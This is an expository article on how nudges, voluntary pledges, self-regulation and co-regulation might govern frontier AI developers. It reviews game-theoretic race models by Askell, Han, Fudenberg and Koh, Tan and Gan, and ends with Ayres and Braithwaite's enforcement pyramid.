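# Behavioural economics and self-regulation as tools for governing AI developers

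## What nudges, voluntary pledges and cooperative regulation are

Behavioural economics is the study of how people make decisions in practice, with limited attention and influenced by habit and other people. Governments have used its findings to steer conduct without bans or taxes. Self-regulation, in which an industry or company writes, applies and polices its own rules, is a separate and older tradition. Officials, campaigners and companies have used both to try to make AI developers more careful. An AI developer here means a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI or xAI. Legislation is slow, and lawmakers usually know less about the technology than the companies do, whereas a behavioural prompt or a promise costs little and can be introduced at once. But these companies profit from moving faster than their rivals, and caution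 slows them down.

### Four tools, from the least compulsion to the most

The tools differ mainly in what happens to a company that ignores them, and ignoring a nudge has no consequences. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein brought the term into public policy with their book *Nudge* (2008). They defined a nudge as any feature of how a choice is presented that predictably changes behaviour "without forbidding any options or significantly changing their economic incentives". Sunstein's *Misconceptions about nudges* (2018) repeats that definition and clarifies what it covers. Reminders, warnings and defaults (the outcome for someone who does nothing) are nudges, but taxes, subsidies and fines are not, however small.

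Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2022), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, built a tool called DocML that nudges people who make AI systems to fill in model cards, short standard documents that describe what a model is for, how well it performs and what ethical risks it carries. DocML appears beside the notebook software in which data scientists write code. It explains each section of the card when the user hovers over its title, links to good examples, and points out empty sections before the user exports the file, but the user can ignore all of this. In a trial with 16 data scientists, three of the eight with the tool wrote something about ethics, and none of the eight without it did. The researchers had reminded everyone about model cards beforehand, so they warned that the trial gives little insight into how well the nudging would work in ordinary conditions.

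DocML also acts on individuals at their desks, which is different from influencing a board's decision about when to release a model. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) write in *Mecha-nudges for Machines* that nudges work by exploiting limited attention and sensitivity to framing. Sunstein dislikes the word "exploit" and points out that many nudges simply inform, as a satellite navigation device does. Either way, a nudge mostly helps people who have overlooked something or not got round to it, and a developer that considered a safety test and skipped it to save a month is in neither position.

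A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company that no law obliges it to make or keep. Examples include the 2023 White House commitments, which were eight promises on safety, security and trust made to the Biden administration. Another is the September 2026 accord on controls and audits, which Donald Trump described as "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). A company that breaks such a promise risks embarrassment, and perhaps the legislation it had hoped to avoid. Voluntary commitments resemble a nudge that Sunstein (2014), in *Nudging*, counted among his ten most important, "precommitment", which works because people who commit themselves to a specific action at a specific time are more likely to carry it out. His examples are people trying to stop smoking or drinking, or to save money.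 These people largely have to overcome their own weakness of will, while a developer has to keep its pledge under competition from other companies.

Self-regulation adds to a pledge written rules, someone who applies them, and some consequence for breaking them, though the line between the two is blurry. The usual AI example is a safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in which a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Managers can hold staff to these rules, but they can also rewrite them.

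In cooperative regulation, the state persuades companies and writes rules with them, keeping penalties in reserve. In one form, co-regulation, companies help write or apply rules that a public authority can enforce. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes close to this. Developers helped draft the code and can choose whether to sign it, but the duties behind it are set in law by the AI Act, and the European Commission can fine companies that breach them. Much of the evidence concerns how much the penalties held in reserve matter. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, noted that observers generally rate the American nuclear operators' self-regulatory body above the chemical industry's. They suggested that one reason is the nuclear body's agreement with a government regulator that can impose meaningful sanctions.

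### Why a developer may choose less safety than society would

Most companies have selfish reasons to make safe products. Customers avoid dangerous ones, courts award damages, and regulators impose fines. Askell and colleagues, all three then at OpenAI, accepted that AI developers face these pressures too, but thought they were weaker than in most industries.

Safety work is expensive. A careful developer pays for better data, more testing and research into a system's social effects, and could have used the same staff and computing power to build a more capable model. Some costs are harder to see on a budget. A speed limit makes a self-driving car slightly worse, and a company that refuses to build a certain kind of facial recognition gives up the revenue. Developers may not recover any of these costs from customers, who can rarely tell a safe model from an unsafe one. The developers often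 cannot tell either, because neural networks are difficult to interpret and nobody can test every possible input.

Much of the harm from a failure falls on people who are neither the company nor its customers, which economists call a negative externality. A car with bad brakes endangers pedestrians as well as its driver, and a biased program that a court buys to assess defendants before trial harms the defendants. Companies spend too little on preventing these harms because they do not bear them. Liability law is supposed to make companies pay for the damage, but it works poorly when the damage is diffuse, such as a general loss of trust in what people read online, or very large. A company cannot pay more than it has, so a catastrophe that costs society a hundred times the company's value weighs no more in its calculations than an accident that only bankrupts it.

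An early leader can also lock in customers, keep its methods secret or patent them, and secure scarce chips, data and researchers before others do. A company that delays to do safety work therefore risks losing these advantages, on top of paying for the work. Askell and colleagues conceded that this is the weakest part of the argument. Companies that enter a market late can copy the pioneer's research and learn from its mistakes, and some economists think that late entrants more often come out ahead. Askell and colleagues presented their analysis as a study of the more pessimistic case, in which arriving first confers at least a moderate advantage. A perpetual contest to stay ahead produces the same pressure as a race with a finishing line, provided that several companies are close together.

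Drug companies also want to be first, but they do not generally compete by skipping safety trials. Askell and colleagues found it most plausible that regulation, liability, self-regulation and market pressure have together made unsafe drugs expensive for the companies that sell them. If so, the trouble with AI is that it lacks these arrangements, and people could build them.

### Changing incentives and changing what developers want

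Baum (2017), in *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence*, divided the available measures into extrinsic and intrinsic ones. Extrinsic measures come from outside the AI community, either as constraints that require or forbid certain designs or as incentives that reward or penalise them. They generally assume that developers would rather do something else, so someone has to check compliance and punish breaches. Intrinsic measures are meant to make developers want the safer design. Baum's examples are social norms among researchers, messages from people researchers respect, framing that makes safe design appealing, and stigma attached to harmful AI.

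He argued that most earlier work had focused on extrinsic measures, and that intrinsic factors can decide whether those measures succeed. Laws that require dog owners to clean up after their dogs mostly work because people accept them, although hardly anyone enforces them. A constitutional ban on burning the American flag might lead to more flag burning, because it would become a protest against censorship. Similarly, AI engineers will look for dangerous behaviour if they think a testing rule is sensible, but will just fill in the form if they think the rule is for show.

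The idea is plausible, but the support for it is thin. Both examples concern individuals, the flag case is a conjecture, and Baum borrowed from fields such as environmental protection because so little research existed on AI. Dog owners who carry a bag also have no competitors to lose ground to, whereas AI companies do. Still, his distinction shows that a pledge can work in two ways. It works extrinsically to the extent that a company keeps its word for fear of bad publicity, and intrinsically if staff come to regard the promise as their own and object when managers want to drop it. Askell and colleagues gave some reason to take the second possibility seriously, noting that employees at technology companies had already shown that they cared about the social effects of what they built. The researchers treated companies as pure profit-seekers only to examine the worst case, and worried that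 describing companies that way could help make it true.

### Safety as a collective action problem

Even if intrinsic measures worked perfectly and every developer wanted to be careful, they might still race. Each could fear that the others would cut corners, and conclude that its own restraint would only give them the lead. This is a collective action problem, in which everyone would do better if all cooperated, but each believes it is in its own interest not to. Askell and colleagues define cooperating as maintaining an acceptable level of investment in safety, and defecting as letting it fall. Companies that cooperate in this sense can still compete over everything else.

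Their analysis starts from the value that one company places on each of four outcomes:

| | Rival cooperates | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| Company cooperates | *a* | *b* |
| Company defects | *c* | *d* |

If the company thinks its rival will cooperate with probability *p*, then cooperating is rational when

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

Five changes therefore make a developer more likely to cooperate: more trust that the rival will cooperate (a higher *p*), a larger gain from joint restraint (a higher *a*), a smaller loss from being the only careful one (a higher *b*), a smaller gain from exploiting a careful rival (a lower *c*), and a worse result when everyone cuts corners (a lower *d*).

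Some invented numbers show why the difference between trust and payoffs matters. Let *a* = 10, *b* = 0, *c* = 8 and *d* = 4. Cooperating is then the better choice if *p* is above two thirds, so a believable promise from the rival could be enough. If *c* rises to 12 because the lead has become more valuable, defecting is better whatever the rival does, and even a promise that the company fully believes can't help. A penalty of 3 for defecting lowers *c* to 9 and *d* to 1, which makes cooperation rational again once *p* exceeds one half. Pledges mainly change *p*, while fines change *c* and *d*. The 2019 paper has no data on which of these situations AI developers are in, and it describes whether a race would produce a collective action problem at all, and how bad it would be, as open questions.

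They proposed four strategies:

1. Promote accurate beliefs about the risks and about how far the companies' interests coincide. Companies that wrongly think their rivals indifferent to safety will not bother to cooperate.
2. Collaborate on shared research and engineering problems, such as methods for verifying what a system can do, within the limits of antitrust law.
3. Open more of AI development to oversight, for example by explaining decisions about releases, admitting outside visitors or paying people who find flaws. Companies can do this step by step, so that none has much to gain by backing out at any one stage.
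4. Reward high standards and penalise low ones, through praise and criticism, money, law, or privileges such as early access to the newest computing hardware.

The first of these works through beliefs, and the second and third largely do too. The fourth bears most directly on the payoffs, and Askell and colleagues allowed for legal penalties as part of it. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a shorter version for general readers, gives two examples of how standards change the payoffs. A maker of USB connectors gains little by departing from the standard, because its plugs would not fit most devices. And when the European Union required lead-free solder in electronics, manufacturers that complied had little to fear from those that did not, because the offenders could not sell there. But the solder rule was a law, and the USB standard needs little enforcement.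 An AI developer that skips a safety test, by contrast, still has a working product it can sell.

Repeated interaction should make cooperation easier, because companies can build trust and retaliate against cheats. A model of a single encounter therefore probably overstates the problem. Askell and colleagues added that the contest may still resemble a single round if progress is very rapid, and this qualification has since become the more important point. They also acknowledged that their model assumes each company can see what the other is doing. In practice, it may be unclear whether a developer is keeping to an agreement, and a rival can't respond to a breach it doesn't detect.

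### What the evidence has to settle

The most basic question is whether companies do what they promise, and a company can adopt the name of a practice without following it. Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing AI models, displays each model's description under the label "Model Card". But Bhat and colleagues found that the site did not check what the descriptions contained, and that most teams using the term failed to provide meaningful documentation.

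A company can also keep a pledge without changing its behaviour, if it pledged to do what it already did or was about to do for commercial reasons. In that case, full compliance does not show that the pledge worked. Judging a pledge's effect requires some idea of what would have happened without it. The DocML trial had eight people work without the tool to provide this comparison. When all the leading developers sign the same pledge on the same day, there is no comparison group.

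It remains unclear whether the change will last under competition. A developer with a comfortable lead can delay a release for another month of tests and still be ahead, so its conduct then is weak evidence of what it will do when a rival catches up.

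## Formal models of when rival developers hold back on their own

Economists and mathematicians have turned to models because there is no comparison group to show what a pledge changes. They specify what each developer gains from speed and loses in a disaster, then work out how profit-seeking companies would behave. The models are useful for finding out which facts matter most, such as whether rivals can see each other's progress and how much of the reward goes to the first developer to succeed. They can't predict what Anthropic or OpenAI will do.

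Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built an early model of a race between AI developers in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), in which each team decides once how much safety to give up for speed. According to a summary in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, they showed that every team can rationally cut its safety spending to win, even when this makes it quite likely that a calamity will leave no winner. They also found that knowing more about their position in the race can make teams more dangerous. Because teams decide only once, they can't watch a rival and respond, as they can in several later models.

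### Pledges backed by penalties

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race of many steps between two developers. At each step, a developer works either safely, at a cost *c* and a speed of 1, or unsafely, at no cost and a higher speed *s*. During the race, the two share a modest market income, and the faster one gets more. The first to make about *W* steps' worth of progress wins a large prize *B*, which they split if they finish together. An unsafe developer loses everything with probability *p*, the disaster risk.

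In their main example the prize works out at 100 per step, against a market income of 4 and a safety cost of 1, so the prize decides almost everything. If we leave the small sums out, a developer's average payoff per step is roughly this:

| | Rival works safely | Rival works unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Developer works safely | *B*/2*W* | 0 |
| Developer works unsafely | (1 − *p*)*sB*/*W* | (1 − *p*)*sB*/2*W* |

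The factor *s* appears because an unsafe developer needs fewer steps to reach the prize. Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones when *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*, but that does not mean developers will choose to work safely. Han and colleagues model a population of developers who tend to copy whoever is doing better. In this population, safe work prevails if it earns more than unsafe work against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals, which requires *p* to be above 1 − 1/(3*s*).

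If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work, the two cutoffs are about 33% and 78%. Below 33%, both developers race, and both earn more than if they had worked safely. Above 78%, both work safely without any encouragement. Between the cutoffs, the pair would do best if both worked safely, but both race.

The middle range contains two different problems. At a disaster risk of 50%, two safe developers earn 50 each and two unsafe ones earn 37.5 each. If only one is unsafe, it earns 75 and its safe rival earns nothing, so each developer does better by being unsafe whatever the other does. At a risk of 70%, a lone unsafe developer earns only 45, less than the 50 it would earn if both were safe. A developer that was sure its rival would be safe would therefore be safe too. One that was unsure might still be unsafe, because a safe developer with an unsafe rival earns nothing, while two unsafe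 developers earn 22.5 each. Trust can help only in the second situation, which begins at a risk of about 67%.

Han and colleagues then let developers pledge to each other, before they start, to work safely. The pledge stands only if both agree. If a developer breaks it, either its rival or an outside institution slows it down. A developer that refuses to pledge can race without penalty. In the simulated population, some developers pledge and then cheat, while others keep their word, and some of those who keep their word also accept a loss to punish cheats. The pledge-keepers race whenever the other side refuses to pledge.

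The rule that pledge-keepers race against any developer that refuses to pledge explains much of the result. Developers that refuse can't exploit the pledge-keepers, while pairs of pledge-keepers enjoy the higher payoff from joint safety. In the lower part of the middle range of risk, pledge-keepers who punish cheats come to dominate. At higher risks most developers work safely without pledging, and at low risks most race openly.

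Blanket punishment, which applies to every unsafe developer whether or not it made a promise, does worse at low risks. If punishment is effective and punishers lose little by using it, developers work safely across much of the range below 33%, where both would earn more by racing. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. A regulator could avoid it by punishing only above the cutoff, but would have to know the risk and the speed advantage before the technology exists, which pledges make unnecessary. When punishers lose a lot by punishing, blanket punishment leaves too much unsafe work in the middle range. Pledges reduce it, although some developers still break them.

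This supports voluntary commitments, but only demanding ones. In the main simulations, the penalty cuts a cheating developer's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, half that of a careful developer. When Han and colleagues halved the institution's penalty, the results in the middle range got weaker. The simulations also assume that someone notices the cheating. A promise that a company can break with only some embarrassment carries no such penalty and doesn't ensure that anyone would notice a breach.

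The model's notion of over-regulation is also questionable. It is based only on the developers' total payoffs, so a 30% chance of disaster can count as beneficial innovation. If the disaster hurt bystanders, the lower cutoff would fall, and some of the caution treated as excessive would be worthwhile. The model also assumes that a disaster ruins only the developer that took the risk, so a careful company's only risk from a reckless rival is losing the prize.

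In a later overview, *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, Han (2022) acknowledged that this work had covered only the extremes of always and never working safely. He also reported that the conflict between individual and joint interest shrinks considerably when some developers have far more connections, and so more influence, than others. However, the simulated population had 100 members who learn by imitation, whereas only a handful of companies train the most capable models, and they presumably think ahead.

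### Restraint enforced by the threat of a race

Companies that think ahead may slow down without government intervention. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) worked out when two profit-maximising firms would do so. The paper appeared in September 2026, the same month that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for pacing.

At every moment, each firm chooses a speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past progress. The capability frontier is the higher of the two firms' capabilities. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research and society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed *g* that is slower than racing. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Once the frontier is above it, a disaster can happen at any moment, and the hazard (the rate at which disasters arrive) stays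 level or increases as the gap widens. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, whichever firm caused it.

A firm's profit grows at a rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate *β* with its rival's. If both firms race, each firm's profit grows at *α* − *β*. If both pace along the threshold, it grows at *g*(*α* − *β*), without any danger. Joint pacing therefore costs each firm (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). A firm that slows down alone loses more, (1 − *g*)*α*, because its rival's progress still reduces its profit at the full rate.

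These two costs divide the possible worlds into three regions. Fudenberg and Koh compare the costs with the "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing exactly as attractive as it is under the true hazard, which may be rising. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies, one for each firm, in which neither firm can do better by changing only its own strategy.

| Effective hazard | What the firms can sustain |
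|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| Between the two cutoffs | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Pacing, but not racing in all circumstances |

In one example, *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *g* is one half, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. Two level firms that pace along the threshold each get a long-run payoff of 0.40 per unit of current profit, while two that race each get about 0.345, so both would rather pace. But a firm with a small lead that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets only 0.340. Slowing down therefore benefits the firm if its rival also slows down, and otherwise leaves it slightly worse off.

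In this middle region, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do, so a public promise or a joint statement could move the industry from one equilibrium to the other. Neither could do so below the lower cutoff, because there each firm would rather have a race than joint restraint.

More generally, Fudenberg and Koh state that if the hazard never exceeds (1 − *g*)*α*, firms that start level on the threshold can pace forever if and only if each values joint pacing at least as much as joint racing at every level of capability they will pass through. The condition is necessary because, by racing, a firm can guarantee itself at least the joint-racing payoff, whatever its rival does. It is sufficient because both firms can threaten to race forever after any departure from pacing, and the threat is credible because racing is the best reply to a racing rival at such hazards. Higher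 risk, faster progress on safety and more patient firms all make pacing easier to sustain.

In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is ahead has to slow down or pause while the other races to catch up, even if its lead took years to build. Both then move along the threshold. When safety is too far behind, the leader prefers to keep racing and accept the danger. In the model, firms care only about their own lost profits, but Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier if firms also counted some of the harm to society.

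### When shared catastrophe does not deter

Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that the prospect of a worse catastrophe does not make companies more careful in a race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human cognitive tasks.

Tan compares the payoffs of the player that deploys first and the one that follows. The system has a value *V* and turns out safe with probability *π*. The leader pays an investment *I* and the follower keeps a share *S* of the value. If the system is unsafe, both suffer a loss *D*:

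Leader: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

Follower: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it drops out when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better once *V* exceeds *I*/((1 − 2*S*)*π*), however large *D* is. Deployment has a positive expected value only above a higher threshold, (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/((1 − *S*)*π*). Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region", in which players deploy although they expect to lose. If the winner keeps everything, the system has an even chance of being safe, the investment is 1 and the loss is 10, players deploy once the system is worth 2, although it would have to be worth 12 to justify the risk. If the loss rises to 100, they still deploy at 2, but the system would have to be worth 102.

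The cancellation is algebraically correct, but it depends on the strong assumption that if one player waits, it becomes a follower and its rival still deploys, just as early and just as dangerously. The comparison leaves out the outcome in which both wait. Fudenberg and Koh include that outcome, and in their model a higher hazard favours restraint. Tan discusses a similar conflict with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which mutual restraint is stable if the harm from misaligned AI outweighs the advantage of moving first. According to Tan, the results differ because Abraham, Kavner and Moon describe players deciding whether to start racing, while the "suicide region" describes a race already under way.

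Tan also shows that if a player believes its own system is safer than its rival's, the catastrophe terms no longer cancel, and the advantage of leading grows by *D* times the difference it sees in the two systems' chances of being safe. A company that fears catastrophe and distrusts its competitors therefore has more reason to hurry. Caring about safety may not make developers slow down, because each may care sincerely and also think itself the most responsible.

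### Hidden progress

Developers often have more capable models in-house than the ones they sell, so Fudenberg and Koh added a delay *L* between building a model and deploying it. Until deployment, the rival can't see the model, and the model earns no profit and creates no risk.

A firm that secretly races while the other paces can build a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival reacts. The rival may then start racing too, but it can't undo the lead, which raises the cheating firm's profits until disaster strikes. Below the lower cutoff, pacing still fails however short the delay, while at or above the upper cutoff it survives any delay. Between the cutoffs, provided the hazard never reaches the upper one, firms can sustain pacing only if the delay is below some maximum.

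That maximum can be very sensitive to the risk. With the profit, safety and discounting figures from the example above, the formula gives a maximum delay of about 0.61 units of time at a constant hazard of 0.9, but only 0.09 at a hazard of 0.6. At the lower hazard, both firms still prefer joint pacing to a joint race, but even a fairly short period of secrecy makes cheating worthwhile.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for example by letting in an evaluator such as the research group METR. The assumption that a model is harmless before release is optimistic, since companies also use unreleased models internally. If those models could cause a disaster, a company that keeps its progress secret may be hiding a danger as well as a lead over its rivals.

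More monitoring does not always help. In *Racing to Ruin*, a companion model from a month earlier, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) assume that firms decide when to stop developing and can't restart. They quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2026 that he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined. Amodei agreed, but doubted that anyone could enforce it. The model describes firms in this position, which want to stop together but not first.

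If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, and each knows that the other is rational, the frontier advances only a limited distance. If news travels slowly, the race can sustain itself forever, which makes disaster certain. Fast enough detection ensures that both firms eventually stop, but it also tempts each firm to let the other stop first and to follow only after confirming it. The frontier therefore goes somewhat too far, roughly in proportion to the delay in detection.

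The firms may also suspect that a rival would never stop. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can at first make things worse, because the firms lose little by waiting for confirmation and neither wants to stop without it. Stopping first and relying on the other to follow becomes worthwhile only when detection is faster still. Partial transparency may therefore be worse than none, which makes the older finding by Armstrong and his co-authors less surprising.

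### One developer slowing down alone

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies what a single developer's restraint could achieve. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three developers divide their computing power between customers, research into more capable models, and safety research, which gets a fixed 5%. When they race, they devote 50% to capability research, get through the period in 18 months, and face a 75% chance of catastrophe.

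Gan traces the excess speed to two forces. The first is competition for a commercial prize. A year's head start multiplies a developer's odds of beating any one rival by about 2.5, which would raise its chance of winning an otherwise even three-way race from one third to 55%. The second is a "hazard externality", in which a developer that speeds up endangers what all three have at stake but considers only its own share.

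To combine them, Gan calculates how much a month of delay must reduce the accumulated hazard before a developer accepts it. If one rule moved everyone together, the figure would be the monthly discount rate, *r*. For one of *N* racing developers it is

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*,

where *κ* measures how strongly an early arrival affects the odds and *π* is the prize's share of the total value at stake. (This is a different *π* from Tan's.) With three developers, a discount rate of 0.25%, a *κ* of 7.5% and a *π* of one half, the hurdle is about 8.3% a month, 33 times as high as under the common rule. Only 0.75 points of that come from discounting and the externality. The contest supplies the rest.

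The best common rule would cut capability research to 0.06% of compute, which is close to a ban, lengthen the period to 69 months and lower the chance of catastrophe to 6%. If the rule could delay arrival by no more than a year, the best version would allow capability research 7.7% of compute and leave a 47% chance of catastrophe.

When only one developer holds back, its rivals slow down somewhat:

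| Research share of the careful developer | Rivals' research share | Catastrophe risk | Risk if all adopted the same share | Part of the common rule's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

So a developer that almost stopped its capability research would bring the risk down from 75% to 57%. That 18-point reduction is large, but most of it would happen even if rivals didn't follow the developer's example. Gan assumes that each developer contributes a third of the total hazard, so with the rivals still spending 50%, the risk would fall to about 61%. Their response accounts for only the remaining four points or so.

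How rivals respond to one developer's restraint depends on the size of the prize. Once the careful developer has dropped out of contention, each remaining one has an even chance of winning, and extra speed adds proportionally less to its expected payoff. But a small amount of restraint can make rivals either slow down or speed up. With three developers, they slow down if the prize is worth more than three times what each developer has at stake regardless of who wins, and speed up if it is worth less. In Gan's baseline, the prize is worth exactly three times that stake, so a small step back by one developer would have no effect on the others.

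A promise by all three to adopt the common share would not hold either, because each would gain by speeding up again. Gan gets this result by assuming that each developer chooses one research share for the whole period, so the others cannot retaliate against a company that breaks its word.

The 75% figure is at the upper end of the range Gan considers. If racing carries a 25% risk instead, a common rule lowers it to about 4%, a reduction of 21 percentage points rather than 69, and the racing developer's hurdle is about 7 times the common rule's. The contest also explains less of the gap between racing and the common rule. Removing the contest while leaving the externality in place closes 69% of the gap, compared with 91% in the baseline. Removing it after the externality closes 20%, compared with 39%. Averaged over both orders, the contest explains 44% of the gap, compared with 65% in the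 baseline.

This affects the choice between Tan's two proposed remedies, which are sharing the prize among the players and making whoever deploys an unsafe system pay for the harm. Sharing the prize reduces what a player gains by winning, so it should do more when the danger is very high. Liability makes the deployer bear the harm to others, but in Tan's two-player model it has to reach twice the loss that each player suffers, and no company could pay that after a global catastrophe.

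Gan finds one other arrangement that would slow developers to the pace they would keep under the common rule. If all of them published every capability finding at once, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full hazard that its research added. This is an ideal case, because in practice developers publish late and keep some research private, and foreign competitors can read whatever they publish.

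### Audits without a speed limit

Gan applied the same model to the September 2026 accord, under which companies promised internal controls and outside audits but accepted no penalties and no limit on the speed of development. In the model, the accord does not slow the race, because each developer gains as much from speeding up as it did before. Turning the four layers of controls and audits into law would make them binding but would still let each company choose its own speed.

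Audits could still reduce the danger by making developers do more safety work. Gan tested this by raising every developer's safety share of compute from 5% to 25%. The chance of catastrophe fell from 75% to about 54%. The developers undid part of the benefit by raising capability research from 50% to 75% of compute. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the chance of catastrophe would be about 4%. When Gan made safety research more productive, racing developers again went faster, which cancelled 26% to 34% of the gain.

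The prediction that the accord will not affect speed is close to an assumption, because developers in the model choose their speed freely and nothing in the accord affects that choice. Gan also says that the model can't show how well the audits would work. Fudenberg and Koh's analysis suggests a use for audits that Gan's leaves out. If an auditor told rivals how capable a company's internal models were, the company would have less time to cheat unseen. But as Gan notes, the accord does not require companies to make audit results public.

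### The number of developers

More competition generally means less caution in these models. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that split scarce resources between speed, which raises their chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of doom. When more firms divide the same total resources, they put a larger share of them into speed. Beyond a critical number of firms, they race even though they expect AGI's arrival to leave them worse off.

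Dziuda explained why in a 2026 article from UChicago Harris, the public policy school where two of the three economists work. A catastrophe hurts a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. This is close to Tan's reasoning, but here it applies only in a crowded market. When there are few enough firms, they expect a positive payoff from AGI. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but makes the outcome safer in the less crowded market and more dangerous in the crowded one. A blanket restriction on computing power could therefore make the outcome less safe where there are few competitors.

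Gan finds the same pattern. Two developers spend 11% of compute on capability research and face a 53% chance of catastrophe, while four spend 95%, the most the model allows, and face an 81% chance. The increase is this large partly because each additional developer in Gan's model brings its own compute instead of taking a share of a fixed total. In another version, where each additional developer also adds its own hazard, developers don't necessarily race harder as their number grows, but the total risk still rose in every case Gan calculated, from one developer to five.

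Competition can also slow companies down. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) show in *AI Safety and Competition* that firms may rush to deploy when moving first brings an advantage, but may also wait too long because each hopes to learn from a rival's experiments. Askell and colleagues conceded that there is doubt about how much arriving first is worth, and the second case adds to it.

### Why the models disagree about going first

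Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are the most hopeful about unilateral restraint. In their model, a firm that convincingly commits to going slower and investing more in safety can lead its competitors to slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. Gan finds that competitors respond only weakly and might even speed up, and in Tan's model waiting achieves nothing.

The models disagree partly because they make different assumptions about whether, and how often, a rival can respond. Tan's players make a single decision to deploy and Gan's choose one speed for the whole race, so the players in both models cannot reward restraint or punish cheating later. Fudenberg and Koh's firms adjust continually, which is why the threat of a race alone can hold them back. If very rapid progress turns the contest into something like a single round, as Askell and colleagues warned it might, the more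 pessimistic models will describe developers better.

Observability matters just as much, because a competitor will act on a commitment only if it is convincing. Outsiders can easily check whether a company has published a safety report it promised, but they can't easily see how it divides its compute. They would need access to the company's records to check a promise to spend less on capability research.

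The models also differ on where the danger comes from. In Gan's model, the hazards of all the developers add up, so any developer that slows down removes some of the risk even if the rest carry on. Fudenberg and Koh assume that only the most advanced AI system counts, so a company in second place that slows down makes nobody safer, and a leader that slows down reduces the risk only until a rival overtakes it. Gan's assumption fits better if many separate systems could each cause a terrible accident, because fewer careless developers would mean fewer accidents. Fudenberg and Koh's fits better if the main worry is the first system that humans can't control, because one careful company among several would change little.

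Whether developers hold back also depends on how large the reward is and how it is divided. If the first developer to succeed takes nearly everything, a company that slows down alone loses its reward to rivals that don't. If customers can easily switch to a better model later, a company loses less by being cautious and releasing a few months late.

### Inputs that nobody has measured

Most of the numbers in these models come from judgement or convenience. Gan acknowledges this by describing the baseline as a scenario. The 18 months, the 75% risk and the assumption that strict safety rules would cut the risk to 40% all come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan uses the assumed reduction to calculate the benefit of a month of safety research. The prize's share of the total value is a guess.

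Gan also assumes that racing developers spend half of their compute on capability research, then chooses the strength of the contest that makes this the rational choice. The model therefore assumes that competition makes developers race and calculates how strong the contest would have to be. No strength reproduces the assumed behaviour if the period lasts less than about 13 months or the risk at full speed is below about 12%. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers give median risk estimates of 5 to 10%, but those estimates don't assume development at full speed, so they should be lower than the figure the model needs.

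Fudenberg and Koh's regions are hard to apply for a different reason. To know whether pacing is possible today, one would have to compare the hazard with the speed of safety progress and the profit from greater capability on one scale, and nobody has a unit for safety progress. The firms in the model also know exactly where the safety threshold lies. Actual developers disagree about how dangerous their systems are, so two companies that both wanted to stay within the threshold could still accuse each other of racing.

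A few of the formal models' inputs could be measured. Customer records could show how much business a developer wins by releasing a month before its rivals, which would help to estimate how strong the competition is. Evaluators with access to developers' internal AI models could measure how far ahead of the public ones they are. The probability of catastrophe can't be estimated from past cases because there is no record of any.

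## The theory of cooperative regulation backed by penalties

In Han and colleagues' model of safety pledges, penalties are automatic and cut a cheating developer's speed by two thirds. Actual regulators have to discover a breach, decide how seriously to take it, and defend that decision in court, usually with fewer staff than the company and less knowledge of its technology. Scholars of regulation have long argued about when an agency in this position should persuade and when it should punish.

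### Persuasion first, penalties in reserve

Responsive regulation, which Ayres and Braithwaite set out in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), combines the two. A regulator starts by assuming that a company will cooperate, and turns to harsher measures only if it doesn't. Ayres and Braithwaite drew these measures as an enforcement pyramid, which is widest at the bottom because the regulator should do most of its work there. In one example, the levels from the bottom up are:

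1. persuasion
2. a warning letter
3. a civil fine
4. criminal prosecution
5. temporary closure or suspension of the company's licence
6. permanent loss of the licence

The levels differ between industries. If a company reforms, the regulator forgives it and treats it as cooperative again.

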